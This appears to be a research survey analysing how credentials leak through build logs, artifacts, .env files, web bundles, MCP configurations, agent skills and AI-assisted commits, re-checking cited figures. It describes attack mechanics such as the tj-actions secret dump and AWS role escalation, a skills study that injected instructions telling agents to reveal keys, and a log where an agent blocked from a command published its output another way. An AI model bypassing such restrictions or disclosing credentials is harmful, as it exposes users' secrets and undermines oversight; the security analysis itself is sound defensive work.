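The best-known count of secrets in build logs is from 2022 and concerns Travis CI, a service that many open-source projects used. Anyone could read the logs of its free users without logging in. Aqua Security's *Public Travis CI Logs (Still) Expose Users to Cyber Attacks* reports that the log numbers ran from about 4.3 million to 774.8 million. The logs dated from January 2013 to May 2022.

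The team requested a random sample of about 8 million numbers. It reports that 42% of random requests returned a log, and that after cleaning the data it had about 73,000 tokens and other credentials. If the 42% applies to this sample, the rate is:

8,000,000 × 0.42 = 3.36 million logs

73,000 ÷ 3.36 million = about 22 credentials per 1,000 logs, or one in every 46

The sample covered about 1/96 of the range of log numbers, so scaling up the 73,000 credentials found in it gives roughly 7 million in all the logs. Aqua writes that more than 770 million logs were available, but only 42% of the numbers it sampled returned a log, which implies about 320 million. Multiplying 770 million by the rate of 22 credentials per 1,000 logs would therefore give too high a total, 17 million.

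Seven million is a reasonable estimate of how many times credentials appear in the logs if the sample was random and most of the 73,000 were real. Aqua doesn't report how many false alarms remained after cleaning. The number of unique secrets is almost certainly lower, because a project that prints its token once will probably print it in every build. If a project printed one token in 500 logs, about five of those logs would be in the sample. Even if Aqua had removed the duplicates and counted the token once, scaling up would count it as 96 tokens.

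The number of credentials that still worked is also uncertain. Aqua reported its findings to the companies that had issued the credentials. Some began replacing keys on a large scale, and others confirmed that at least half of the findings were live. Aqua doesn't name these companies or say how many credentials each one checked, so the 50% can't be applied to all 73,000. Aqua only assumed that at least 10 to 20% of the thousands of GitHub tokens in the sample were live. The logs went back nine years, so the live share of the whole collection could plausibly be below 50%.

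Travis CI masked most of the tokens in its logs. It often masked values labelled "github_token", but Aqua found about 20 variations of the name whose values were not masked. The 22 per 1,000 therefore covers only tokens that were left unmasked.

Travis CI replied to Aqua that the access was "by design". In 2015, it had already reported an attack on its public logs that seemed to be aimed at GitHub tokens, and had responded by limiting the rate of requests. Other researchers published similar findings in 2019. Aqua found that the limits slowed requests but didn't stop a determined attacker.

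Moriconi and colleagues describe Travis CI as gradually losing popularity, especially among open-source projects, and GitHub Actions as the most popular service among these projects. GitHub deletes public workflow logs after at most 90 days, so no comparable archive builds up. But any secret in a log still available was printed within the last 90 days, so its owner has had less time to revoke it.

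### Tokens in saved build files

A workflow can also save files, such as the finished program or a test report. GitHub calls these artifacts and keeps them for up to 90 days. In a public project, other people can download them. *ArtiPACKED* (Avital, 2024) searched the artifacts of popular open-source projects and found working tokens. GitHub itself had issued most of them, but there were also tokens for several cloud services.

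GitHub gives every job a temporary token, the GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets the workflow act on its own repository. The standard step that copies the repository onto the runner saved this token in the hidden .git folder by default. Many developers uploaded the whole project folder, including the token, as an artifact. In other projects, the code-checking tool super-linter wrote all environment variables to a log file, which developers uploaded to help with troubleshooting. The tool's maintainers changed this after Avital reported it. None of these tokens were in the repositories, so a scan of the source code would have missed them.

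At first, the leaked GITHUB_TOKENs were useless, because each expired at the end of its job and GitHub released artifacts only after the whole workflow finished. In February 2024, GitHub began releasing artifacts while a workflow was still running. Avital then used a token before it expired to create a harmless branch in a Red Hat project he had no write access to. Most of the workflows he had listed gave their token permission to change the repository's contents. A second kind of token, which manages saved files, remained valid for about six hours.

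Avital writes that he could have compromised dozens of projects and names 17 repositories, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Red Hat. Large, well-run projects made this mistake, but he doesn't say how many repositories he searched, so we can't tell from his work how common it was. GitHub classed his report as "informational" and left it to users to secure their artifacts.

GitHub later had a similar problem with CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws in code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-24362* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, when a scan failed, CodeQL could upload a diagnostic artifact containing the job's environment variables, in some cases including a valid GITHUB_TOKEN. Newer versions fix the fault.

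### The tj-actions compromise

Developers often build workflows from ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files modified by a change. On 14 March 2025, researchers discovered that attackers had altered it and redirected its existing version labels to the altered code. Projects that used the action by version label then ran the attackers' code without changing anything themselves. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attack had begun in November 2024 and passed through several other projects first.

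The altered action searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the log. GitGuardian's analysis shows that the action looked for values labelled as secret, so registering a secret made it easier to find. The code encoded the results twice in Base64, which Legit Security says was done to avoid automated detection. The encoding also prevented masking from recognising the secrets, but anyone who could read the log could decode them.

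The first figure to circulate was the number of repositories that used the compromised action. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, as putting it at over 23,000. Reports soon used this figure as a measure of the damage. Stiliadis (2025), in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, repeated it and wrote that the attack was affecting thousands of CI pipelines. SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* later gave 23,000 as the initial count of affected projects.

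Two companies then counted the actual leaks. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports the figures from Endor Labs, where Stiliadis works:

| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | 5,416 repositories | about 14,000 repositories |
| Ran during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflows |
| Leaked secrets or showed signs of the attack | 218 repositories | 276 workflows |

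The 218 repositories are less than 1% of the 23,000, but 36% of those that ran the workflow at the time. The attack was short, and many projects didn't run the action during the three and a half days that CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told organisations to check. Others were safe because they had specified an exact commit, which the attackers could not redirect, instead of a version label.

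Both counts may be too low, because some owners had already deleted their logs. GitGuardian found 256 runs without logs, in 237 repositories. Even if all of these runs had leaked, and each affected run belonged to a different repository, the total would be about 530, or less than 4% of the 14,000.

GitGuardian found 603 secrets in the remaining logs. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary GitHub tokens, which expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. The other 137 included AWS keys, Docker Hub logins, personal GitHub tokens and credentials for cloud.gov, a hosting service for US government agencies. That is about one longer-lasting secret for every two affected workflows.

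Only 1% of the leaked secrets, or about six, still worked when GitGuardian tested them. The company interprets this as a sign that owners reacted quickly. That is probably true for some, but 77% of the secrets would have expired without any action, and six of the remaining 137 would be about 4%. Scanners also can't test every type of secret.

The GhostAction attack of September 2025 suggests that runners often have access to longer-lived secrets than this. Cybersecurity Help's *Massive GitHub supply chain attack exposes over 3,300 secrets across 800+ repos* reports that attackers added malicious workflows to 817 repositories and took over 3,300 secrets, about four per repository. The secrets included tokens for npm, Docker Hub and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. But the attackers may have favoured repositories with valuable secrets, and they sent the data to their own server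 instead of printing it in the logs.

In private repositories, the tj-actions leak exposed secrets to a smaller group. Legit Security warns that anyone with access to the build logs could have read the secrets, including outside contractors who normally can't see them. An agent with permission to read logs so that it can explain failed builds would have the same access.

### Logs of AI agents at work

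Nobody seems to have repeated Aqua's count for GitHub Actions, although the data exist. Moriconi and colleagues collected 513,492 logs from active repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Khelifi and colleagues collected 562,877 sets of logs from workflows in which AI agents do recurring tasks, such as sorting bug reports. Neither team reports searching its logs for secrets. Both teams published their collections, so any secret in them stays readable after GitHub has deleted the original log.

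*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) comes closest to such a search, but it examines applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, rather than their builds. It traces secrets and users' inputs through an application's code to the commands that write to its log, with the results checked by hand. Tracing can reveal even secrets that have no recognisable format.

The agent workflows could put secrets into logs in a new way. Khelifi and colleagues found that the logs can record an agent's messages, the tools it uses and the responses it receives. If an agent opens a configuration file with a hardcoded password, the file's contents could end up in a public log, even if the agent never uses the password. Masking wouldn't remove the password if nobody had registered it.

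Restricting the agent's commands may not prevent this. In one log, an agent tried to publish its summary of a bug report with a command that included "cat", which prints a file's contents. When the workflow's rules blocked the command, the agent wrote "Let me use a different approach" and published the summary another way. It was only doing its assigned task, but an agent blocked from reading a file one way could similarly still read it if it has another way.

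## Environment files and live websites

The usual advice is to put secrets in an .env file instead of hardcoding them. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a guide to building web software, explains that settings should be kept separate from code because they differ between a developer's laptop, the test server and the live site, while the code stays the same. Developers have separated the two properly if they could publish the code at any moment without exposing a credential.

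The guide itself recommends environment variables over files, because developers can easily commit a settings file by mistake. An .env file is a compromise between the two, because a small program such as dotenv reads it and turns each line into an environment variable.

This protects a secret from people who see only the code, but not from an agent working in the project folder.

### How a private setting becomes public

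An .env file can leak without entering a repository. A web server sends visitors files from a particular folder. If a developer copies the whole project there, including the .env file, anyone may be able to read the file by adding "/.env" to the site's address. GCVE's *CVE-2017-16894* (2017), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes how outsiders could obtain passwords this way from sites built with Laravel, a toolkit for the programming language PHP.

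A build tool can also publish the values in an environment file without publishing the file itself. An online shop's program, for example, runs partly on the company's server and partly in the customer's browser. Before a release, the build tool combines the browser code into a few large files called bundles and replaces the names of environment variables with their values. Every visitor downloads these bundles, so any secret in them is public.

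Some settings, such as the ID of a visitor-statistics account, have to be in the code a website sends to browsers, so build tools use prefixes to tell public settings from private ones. *Env Variables and Modes*, a manual page for the build tool Vite, gives an example with two settings, VITE_SOME_KEY and DB_PASSWORD. Only the first goes into the browser code, because its name starts with VITE_. Since the protection depends on the name, a developer or a coding agent could publish a private key by adding the prefix to "fix" an error where browser code can't read it.

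Next.js, another tool for building websites, uses the prefix NEXT_PUBLIC_ in the same way. But it also lets developers list variables in its own configuration file, and it always includes those in the bundle, whatever their names.

### What an extortion campaign collected

Unit 42's *Leaked Environment Variables Allow Large-Scale Extortion Operation in Cloud Environments*, published in August 2024, contains a rare count of .env files that anyone could read on the web. It describes attackers who used AWS keys from such files to enter companies' cloud accounts, where they ran a program that requested the .env file from one web address after another. They also copied and deleted the companies' stored data and demanded a ransom.

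The attackers had left their storage open, so Unit 42 could read their list of targets and their results. The list had more than 230 million entries, and the attackers could copy the .env files of at least 110,000 domains. That is about one domain for every 2,100 targets, but it's a weak estimate of how many websites expose their settings, because the targets included IP addresses as well as domains and it is unclear how many of them the program had already tried. The program also looked for files that mentioned the email service Mailgun, so it may have skipped others. There seems to be no independent count of websites that expose these files.

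Unit 42 found over 90,000 unique variables in the files. That is less than one per domain, but one of the files had more than 40 settings, so the figure probably covers only some kinds of variable. Unit 42 first says the variables contained access keys or credentials, then adds that not all of the leaks necessarily included secrets. Palo Alto Networks' *The 90,000 Credential Wake-Up Call* (2025), a later podcast episode from Unit 42's parent company, calls all 90,000 "credentials".

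About 7,000 of the variables, or 8%, belonged to cloud services. Unit 42 calls these access keys, but its breakdown suggests that fewer of them were keys. The six most common kinds of cloud and online-service secret ranged from 1,185 AWS keys down to 27 tokens for the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Any provider missing from that list should have had no more than 27, so the total could reach 7,000 only if the files contained keys for hundreds of providers. The 7,000 may include repeated keys or harmless settings, such as the name of a storage folder. The AWS keys made up 1.3% of the variables, or one key for every 93 domains.

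Unit 42 did not test whether any of the credentials worked, but its categories give a rough idea of what an agent might find in a live site's .env file. Database and email variables were each more common than cloud service variables, so the database password in the checkout example is realistic.

The AWS key that Unit 42 followed didn't have administrator rights, and AWS refused when the attackers tried to start new servers. But the key let them create roles, which are sets of permissions that programs can take on, and choose what those roles allowed, so they created one with unlimited access to the account. Their first request was the one TruffleHog uses to verify AWS keys, which would not have revealed what the key could be used to do.

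### Live secrets in the browser

Demir and colleagues searched everything a browser receives when it opens a page. They used the HTTP Archive, a collection of recorded visits to the sites that Chrome users visit most. The recordings from September 2025 cover the home pages of 11.9 million sites on 9.3 million domains, because many domains have several sites, such as shop.example.com and blog.example.com.

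TruffleHog's patterns matched 557 types of credential in this data. The team tested only those for 14 services where misuse could do serious damage:

| Service | Candidates | Live | Share live | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram (messaging) | 219 | 186 | 85% | 257 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 130 | 66 | 51% | 120 |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% | 322 |
| SendGrid (email) | 255 | 100 | 39% | 2,898 |
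| Twilio (text messages and calls) | 295 | 99 | 34% | 116 |
| Bitly (short links) | 207 | 57 | 28% | 400 |
| Mailchimp (newsletters) | 492 | 124 | 25% | 142 |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud) | 377 | 73 | 19% | 92 |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% | 4,693 |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% | 256 |
| RazorPay (payments) | 1,768 | 134 | 8% | 166 |
| Alibaba (cloud) | 569 | 29 | 5% | 42 |
| Cloudflare (website delivery) | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% | 28 |
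| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% | 272 |

The share of live secrets depends mostly on the pattern. A Telegram token consists of a number, a colon and a key, and little else on a web page looks like that. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub also accepts any 40 characters that could be a hexadecimal number, which includes many session IDs and file checksums. (The text of the paper gives GitHub's rate as 0.0001%. But 119 divided by 1.9 million is 0.00006, so the team may have rounded this and forgotten to convert it to a percentage.)

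GitHub and Cloudflare together account for more than 99% of the candidates. Of the other 7,518 candidates, 1,609 (21%) were live. The overall rate of 0.09% is therefore almost useless for estimating how likely a well-formed Stripe or AWS key is to work.

According to Demir and colleagues, the rejected candidates for services such as AWS, Stripe and OpenAI were real keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced. This is plausible for many of them, but invented example keys would also have failed the test.

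The paper's total of 9,804 affected websites is the sum of the last column, so a site with keys for two services counts twice. The secrets were on 5,693 domains, about one in 1,600 of those examined. The true share is higher, since the team looked only at home pages and tested only 14 services.

### How the secrets got there

About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript files, the code that runs in the browser, and 62% of those were in bundles made by common build tools. In their abstract, Demir and colleagues write that these secrets appear "exclusively" in bundles, and they argue that a scan of the source code would have missed them. A scan would miss a secret that the build tool copied from an .env file outside the repository, but a secret that a developer had hardcoded would be in both the source code and the bundle. The team identified bundles by the marks that build tools leave in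 them and did not compare them with the source code, so the data don't show how often each case occurred.

Websites also load files from other companies, for example for advertising. These third-party files contained 16% of the live secrets but affected far more than 16% of the sites. One secret in a script from likr.tw accounted for 3,752 cases, and files from bestfreecdn.com accounted for 2,633. If each case is one site in the table, these two domains account for about 65% of the total, which probably also explains why AWS and SendGrid have so many more sites than the other services. In that case, correcting the files on these two domains would have fixed most of the affected sites.

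Site owners can leak secrets in code that loads from a third party's address. Google Tag Manager, for instance, lets site owners add their own code to a page but delivers it from Google's domain. Demir and colleagues found 20 different live secrets there and attribute them mainly to the site owners.

After the team notified more than 1,700 sites of the leaks, 40 explained what had gone wrong. Eight blamed bundling. One had used an add-on that copied every environment variable into the build, including private ones that the browser code never used. Another had given a private Cloudflare token a name beginning with "PUBLIC_". A third had disguised its keys so that scanners would not report them. These replies are useful examples, but there are too few to tell how common each cause is.

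Two thirds of the exposures were in plain text, and the rest used Base64 or a similar encoding, which an agent could easily reverse.

Some of the secrets gave access to much more than the website. Anyone with the 119 GitHub tokens could change 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 of these, and some gave access to none. Owners didn't always know what their tokens allowed. A developer of software for the radio transmitters in drones and toys told the researchers that an exposed token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access.

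### The Common Crawl scan and keys meant to be public

An earlier scan found many more live secrets. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that Truffle Security searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI companies use to train language models. TruffleHog confirmed 11,908 live secrets of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million of the 2.67 billion pages, or about one in 970. Leon suspects that such pages teach language models to write hardcoded secrets, but he did not test this.

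Demir and colleagues criticise the scan for missing secrets that appear only when a browser runs a page's scripts. In their own data, only 478 cases, or 5%, were in the HTML that the server sends first. But Leon's scan covered an average of 56 pages per site instead of one. It found nearly 1,500 Mailchimp keys, compared with 124 in the later study, or about three times as many per site. Part of the difference may be because Truffle Security got service providers to revoke several thousand keys before Demir and colleagues collected their data.

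They also object that Leon exaggerated the danger by counting keys that owners can safely publish. One key in his data supports this. It belonged to WalkScore, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, and appeared 57,029 times on 1,871 subdomains. A stranger could probably do little harm with it.

Demir and colleagues chose more sensitive services but could not avoid the problem entirely. Nine of the explanations they received described the exposed key as safe. One company had published an AWS key that could only add data to a particular stream, and it kept using the key because a safer design would have cost more. However, several recipients who considered their keys harmless were wrong about the keys' permissions.

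A key can also become sensitive after its owner has published it. For years, Google told developers that they could put the keys for services such as Google Maps in web pages. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the same keys could gain access to Gemini, Google's AI model, if someone later switched it on in the same Google Cloud project. The programmer Willison (2026) points out that anyone with a Gemini key can open private files and run up charges, so nobody should publish one.

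Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, including some belonging to Google. That is more than all the live secrets in the study by Demir and colleagues, who did not test Google keys. A count that excluded keys meant to be public would have missed all 2,863. Google began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini after Truffle Security reported them.

### How long they stay online and what happens after a warning

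Demir and colleagues searched recordings of the same pages from up to five years earlier to find out how long the secrets had been exposed. The average was 12 months and the longest 60. The sample contains only secrets that were still online and live in September 2025, so the average isn't the typical lifetime of an exposed secret. Leaving out secrets that owners fixed quickly makes it too high. But the sampled secrets were still exposed when the measurement ended, so their full exposure was longer than the study could record.

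The team also reports that owners remove about 10% of secrets per month without being warned. This is doubtful, because a secret that disappeared before September 2025 couldn't be in the sample. The 10% may be secrets that had been online for less than a month.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the site owners or, where a third party was responsible, that company. More than half of the 9,746 emails bounced, but the team reached 71% of the sites it tried to notify. It checked the secrets every day for two weeks and once more after almost six months:

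| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 (−50%) | 1,019 (−27%) |
| Secrets still live | 1,175 | 865 (−26%) | 660 (−44%) |

(The starting numbers differ, probably because some services blocked the team's test requests.)

In the first two weeks, owners removed secrets from their pages about twice as often as they revoked them. By the last check, the number of live secrets had fallen further, but 56% still worked.

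The number of secrets on the websites rose again between the second and third checks. Demir and colleagues suspect that developers republished some by accident, for example with a later build. Some sites may also have begun to block the team's daily visits, which would have made secrets seem to disappear in the first two weeks.

The emails probably caused much of the early decline, but the study had no comparison group of owners who weren't warned. The team also alerted large providers such as AWS, which may have acted on their own. AWS keys had the most revocations, at 122, while Telegram and Bitly had one each.

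Leon didn't try to contact the owners of about 12,000 secrets. He thought many of them would not know what a secret was. Truffle Security instead approached the service providers with the most affected customers, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. By comparison, the number of live secrets fell by 515 in the six months after the emails to site owners.

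## Secrets in agent configuration, skills and AI-assisted commits

An agent has to log in to the services it uses to search the web, read a company's tickets or query its database. Developers often put the secrets for these logins in the agent's configuration files. They also use agents to write code, which can contain hardcoded secrets like any other code.

### MCP configuration files

Many AI applications connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The tools come from MCP servers, which are often small programs on the user's computer. An MCP configuration file tells the application which servers to start and what settings to give them. To let an agent query the online shop's database, a developer would add an entry with the name of an MCP server program for databases and the database's address,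 user name and password. The developer could refer to an environment variable instead, but typing the password is quicker.

The agent doesn't need the password, because the MCP server logs in for it. The server may offer only queries that read data, while the password also allows changes. An agent that opens the configuration file can therefore gain more access than the developer intended.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which needed credentials. More than half (53%) relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. With OAuth, the user logs in and the application receives a token, so nobody has to type a key into a file. Setup guides also encourage hardcoding. GitGuardian found popular guides that put the key in the command that starts the server or in the settings in the same file. Examples for the PostgreSQL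 database include a full address with user name and password. A developer who follows such a guide replaces the placeholder with a real secret.

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025, a small part of the 28.6 million new secrets it counted that year. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were live when the company found them. GitGuardian also published the most common types:

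| Type of live secret | Share | Number (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Google API keys | 19.2% | about 410 |
| PostgreSQL addresses with login | 14.0% | about 300 |
| Firecrawl (web pages for AI models) | 11.9% | about 250 |
| Perplexity (AI search) | 11.2% | about 240 |
| Brave Search | 11.0% | about 230 |
| All others | 32.7% | about 690 |

(The web page also gives the 14% as a share of all secrets in MCP files, but its chart covers only the live ones.)

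About a third of the live secrets belong to the three search and web page services. The roughly 300 PostgreSQL logins matter more because they give direct access to the data. Some logins that failed the test may still work from inside a company's network.

GitGuardian doesn't say how many MCP files it searched, so we can't tell from its count how often such a file contains a secret. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that Hush Security analysed around 82,000 configuration files and found a hardcoded secret in 12% of the places meant for a credential. The rest held placeholders, references to environment variables or protected storage, instructions to ask the user, or nothing. Hush also examined the history of 7,681 configurations with credentials. If those were all the files with a hardcoded secret, about 9% of the 82,000 contained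 one.

Hush didn't test whether any of the secrets worked. It recognised them by their format or, failing that, by their randomness and the name of the setting. More than half (55%) were generic and so hard to test, which may help explain why GitGuardian found such a low share to be live. Hush also estimated that 24% of the secrets were of types that give broad access and never expire by default, though owners may have restricted particular keys.

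Both counts cover only files that developers published. Developers have less reason to keep keys out of files they expect to stay private, so the files on their own machines, where an agent would be working, probably contain secrets more often. Scanners can also miss some files because applications store these settings differently. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a tool that has to read nine formats.

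Secrets in these files are also exposed to the MCP servers themselves. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with agent setups. Of the 1,063 that contained MCP configuration, 24.5% had at least one entry that named a server program without fixing its version. The application may download a newer version the next time it starts the server. If attackers had altered that version, as they did with tj-actions, they would receive any key in the server's settings.

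### Files that agents write

Agents also save secrets themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the whole command, including any password, in a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in 103,617 public repositories. In 1,994 of those repositories, about one in 52, Apiiro found a total of 2,539 secrets, including a cloud key with administrator rights and the password to a database of medical records.

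The Russian-language article *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026) describes all 2,539 secrets as working. But Cybernews calls them only "real", which may mean only that they weren't placeholders, so 2,539 is not a reliable count of live secrets.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of repositories by adding it to a list of files that Git ignores on the developer's machine. The list isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect the file on another computer, and it has no effect if a developer has already committed the file. Scanners often miss these secrets because a password in the middle of a command looks like an ordinary word.

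Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, replied that developers had created the published files and added them to repositories by hand. But in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, the commit with the secret listed Claude as a co-author. That makes his explanation doubtful for about half of the cases, though it doesn't prove that the agent chose to include the file, since a developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

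Apiiro also found secrets in saved conversations with agents and in the notes that agents keep for later sessions. OpenClaw, an AI assistant, became popular in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in users' public OpenClaw folders, including one that gave full control of a financial company's servers.

### Skills that print their users' keys

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as collecting data from websites. If the task involves an online service, the skill needs a key. Some authors write a skill for themselves and later publish it with their own key still inside. Other skills read the user's key from an environment variable or an .env file. Their scripts can do this because they usually run on the user's computer with the same access as the agent, which is another case of ambient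 authority.

For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues copied the contents of SkillsMP, a large marketplace, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. They searched these for words and patterns that suggest credentials, then kept the 3,156 skills whose instructions seemed to handle a credential in a risky way or whose scripts passed one to a command that prints, saves or sends data.

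The team ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container, using mock credentials with a unique marker for each skill to recognise them in the output. Each skill had three ordinary runs, in which the agent did the skill's advertised job, and three hostile runs, in which the material it processed also contained an instruction to reveal the key. The team kept a skill in the study if a credential leaked in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

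Three researchers then reviewed the remaining 1,427 skills. They cleared 907 because using the credential that way was a declared and necessary part of the job. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues between them:

| When credentials leaked | Careless skills | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| In a hostile run, and in at most one ordinary run | 237 | 0 |
| In both kinds of run | 19 | 72 |
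| In ordinary runs only | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 437 | 83 |

The careless skills accounted for 1,371 of the issues. Of these, 1,007 (73.5%) exposed a credential in printed output or a similar response, mostly because the developer had printed it while debugging and forgotten to remove the command. An ordinary program would show this output on the developer's screen, but when an agent runs the script, the output enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from. One skill for Google's office programs printed the user's OAuth tokens, which gave the agent the tokens without it having to open any file. Tokens printed this way may also end up in a saved conversation or a build log.

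These keys belong to the person who uses the skill and aren't part of the published package, so a scan of the marketplace would not find them. The more usual kind of leak, a secret hardcoded in the package, affected 107 skills, or 0.6% of the sample. If that rate holds for the whole marketplace, about 1,070 skills are affected. The real number is probably higher, because the code analysis followed credentials only within single functions and covered only Python and JavaScript.

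In about 72% of the skills with hardcoded secrets, the commit messages mentioned AI tools. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit of hardcoding. But they don't give the percentage for skills without hardcoded secrets, which could be just as high because people who write skills for agents probably also use agents to write code.

In a test with mock credentials, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) revealed a credential through some output while running. The abstract also states that 89.6% of the leaked credentials are "immediately exploitable", but the percentage is a share of skills. Because the credentials were mock ones, it doesn't measure how many real secrets would work.

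The paper reports that these 466 skills leaked during normal execution, but its classification doesn't support this. Only 283 skills (54%) leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once unless the material contained a hostile instruction. The better estimate for an agent doing ordinary work is therefore 54%. The paper also reports that the 54 skills outside the 466 leaked nothing while running, even though the team had kept only skills that seemed to leak in a run.

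### Possible leaks in the code of MCP servers

The results that an MCP server returns also enter the model's context. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, collected the code of 10,655 servers from GitHub and public registries. They used GitHub's CodeQL to look for paths that could expose a sensitive value, for example from a variable named "api_key" to a log, a web request or the server's answer to the model. They also looked for hardcoded secrets, and in total found a leakage risk in 1,317 servers (12.4%).

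This is a count of servers whose code could expose something. The team did not run the servers or test any secrets, and some of the exposed values are personal data, such as email addresses. Its rules matched the following numbers of servers, some of which appear in several rows:

| What the code does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Prints or logs a value that looks like a credential | 1,110 |
| Prints or logs personal data | 628 |
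| Contains a hardcoded secret | 293 |
| Passes a sensitive value to an outside service or the model | 43 |
| Reads a sensitive file, such as .env | 18 |
| Passes the contents of such a file to an outside service or the model | 10 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that servers can send secrets to the model without anyone noticing. At most 53 servers (0.5%) had a path that could do this, and some of those paths are harmless. For example, one server in the paper puts its Brave Search key in a web request, apparently just to authenticate with Brave. Keys written to logs are a far more common problem. A logged key usually stays on the computer, but an agent that reads the log to find out why the server failed would see it.

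The 293 servers with hardcoded secrets are 2.7% of the total, compared with 0.6% of skills. The two teams used different rules to decide what counted as a secret, which may explain part of the difference.

Yan and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, which is good evidence that the paths exist in the code. They also report no missed leaks, but they checked only servers that the tool had flagged, so they could not have found any.

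### Commits with Claude Code as co-author

GitGuardian says that 3.2% of the commits Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Like the 1.5%, the 3.2% seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits that contain a secret. Claude Code's commits made up 0.4% of the total and contained 0.9% of the secrets, which works out at about 3.3 secrets per 100 commits.

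The report's monthly curve doesn't fit its yearly figure of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000. The curve peaks at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and falls to 13 by December. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month.

Rounding can't explain this, because most of the commits came late in the year. Claude Code co-authored 22 public commits in January and 2.16 million in December, about 28% of the year's total. Even if the rate had been at its peak in every other month, the average would have been:

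0.28 × 13 + 0.72 × 31 = about 26 secrets per 1,000 commits

The average was probably even lower, because the rate fell after August while the number of commits grew. The yearly and monthly figures may count different things, such as occurrences and unique secrets, but GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. On the monthly curve, the rate for human commits is about 13 per 1,000. By that measure, Claude Code's commits leaked at most twice as often as human commits over the year, and probably less.

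Even if the ratio is correct, it does not show that the agent causes leaks. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as the average commit, which gave secrets more places to appear. At the August peak, its leak rate was 2.4 times the human rate, so its rate per line was perhaps only 1.2 times as high.

The developers who used Claude Code may also have been less experienced than those who didn't. Many developers on public GitHub in 2025 were beginners, who may be more likely both to use an agent and to hardcode a password. GitGuardian didn't compare developers with similar experience.

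GitGuardian may also misclassify some commits, because it identifies AI-assisted ones by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. If developers delete this line, their commits count as human. Even when the line is present, it doesn't show who wrote the secret. The developer may have typed it, or the commit may have included a settings file like those that Apiiro found.

By December, the rates for Claude Code and human commits were nearly the same. GitGuardian links the fall in Claude Code's rate to the release of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate was already falling after August. Smaller commits could also explain the fall. The report says in one place that the two kinds of commit were similar in length by the end of the year, but in another that Claude Code's "remain consistently larger". If Claude Code's commits were still larger, they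 leaked less per line than human commits.

### An independent comparison of five agents

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied pull requests opened by five coding agents and by people between December 2024 and July 2025. All came from repositories with more than 100 stars. He searched the added lines for patterns that suggest hardcoded credentials and found them in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The agents differed widely:

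| Author | Pull requests searched | With a credential pattern | Median size in lines (all pull requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 0.5% | 63 |
| Cursor | 571 | 0.5% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 241 | 3.3% | 495 |
| People | 1,225 | 2.2% | 52 |

Claude Code's 3.3% represents about eight pull requests. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 6.4%, which includes the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests were also more than nine times as long as the human ones, so its rate per line may well have been lower than the human rate.

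The low average for agents mostly reflects Codex, which opened 59% of the agent pull requests that Kraishan searched. People may also have given the agents simpler tasks that rarely involved a login. Many of the agents' pull requests came from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample, although Kraishan describes the human sample as matched. He didn't check whether the strings he found were real secrets, so some may be test passwords or placeholders.

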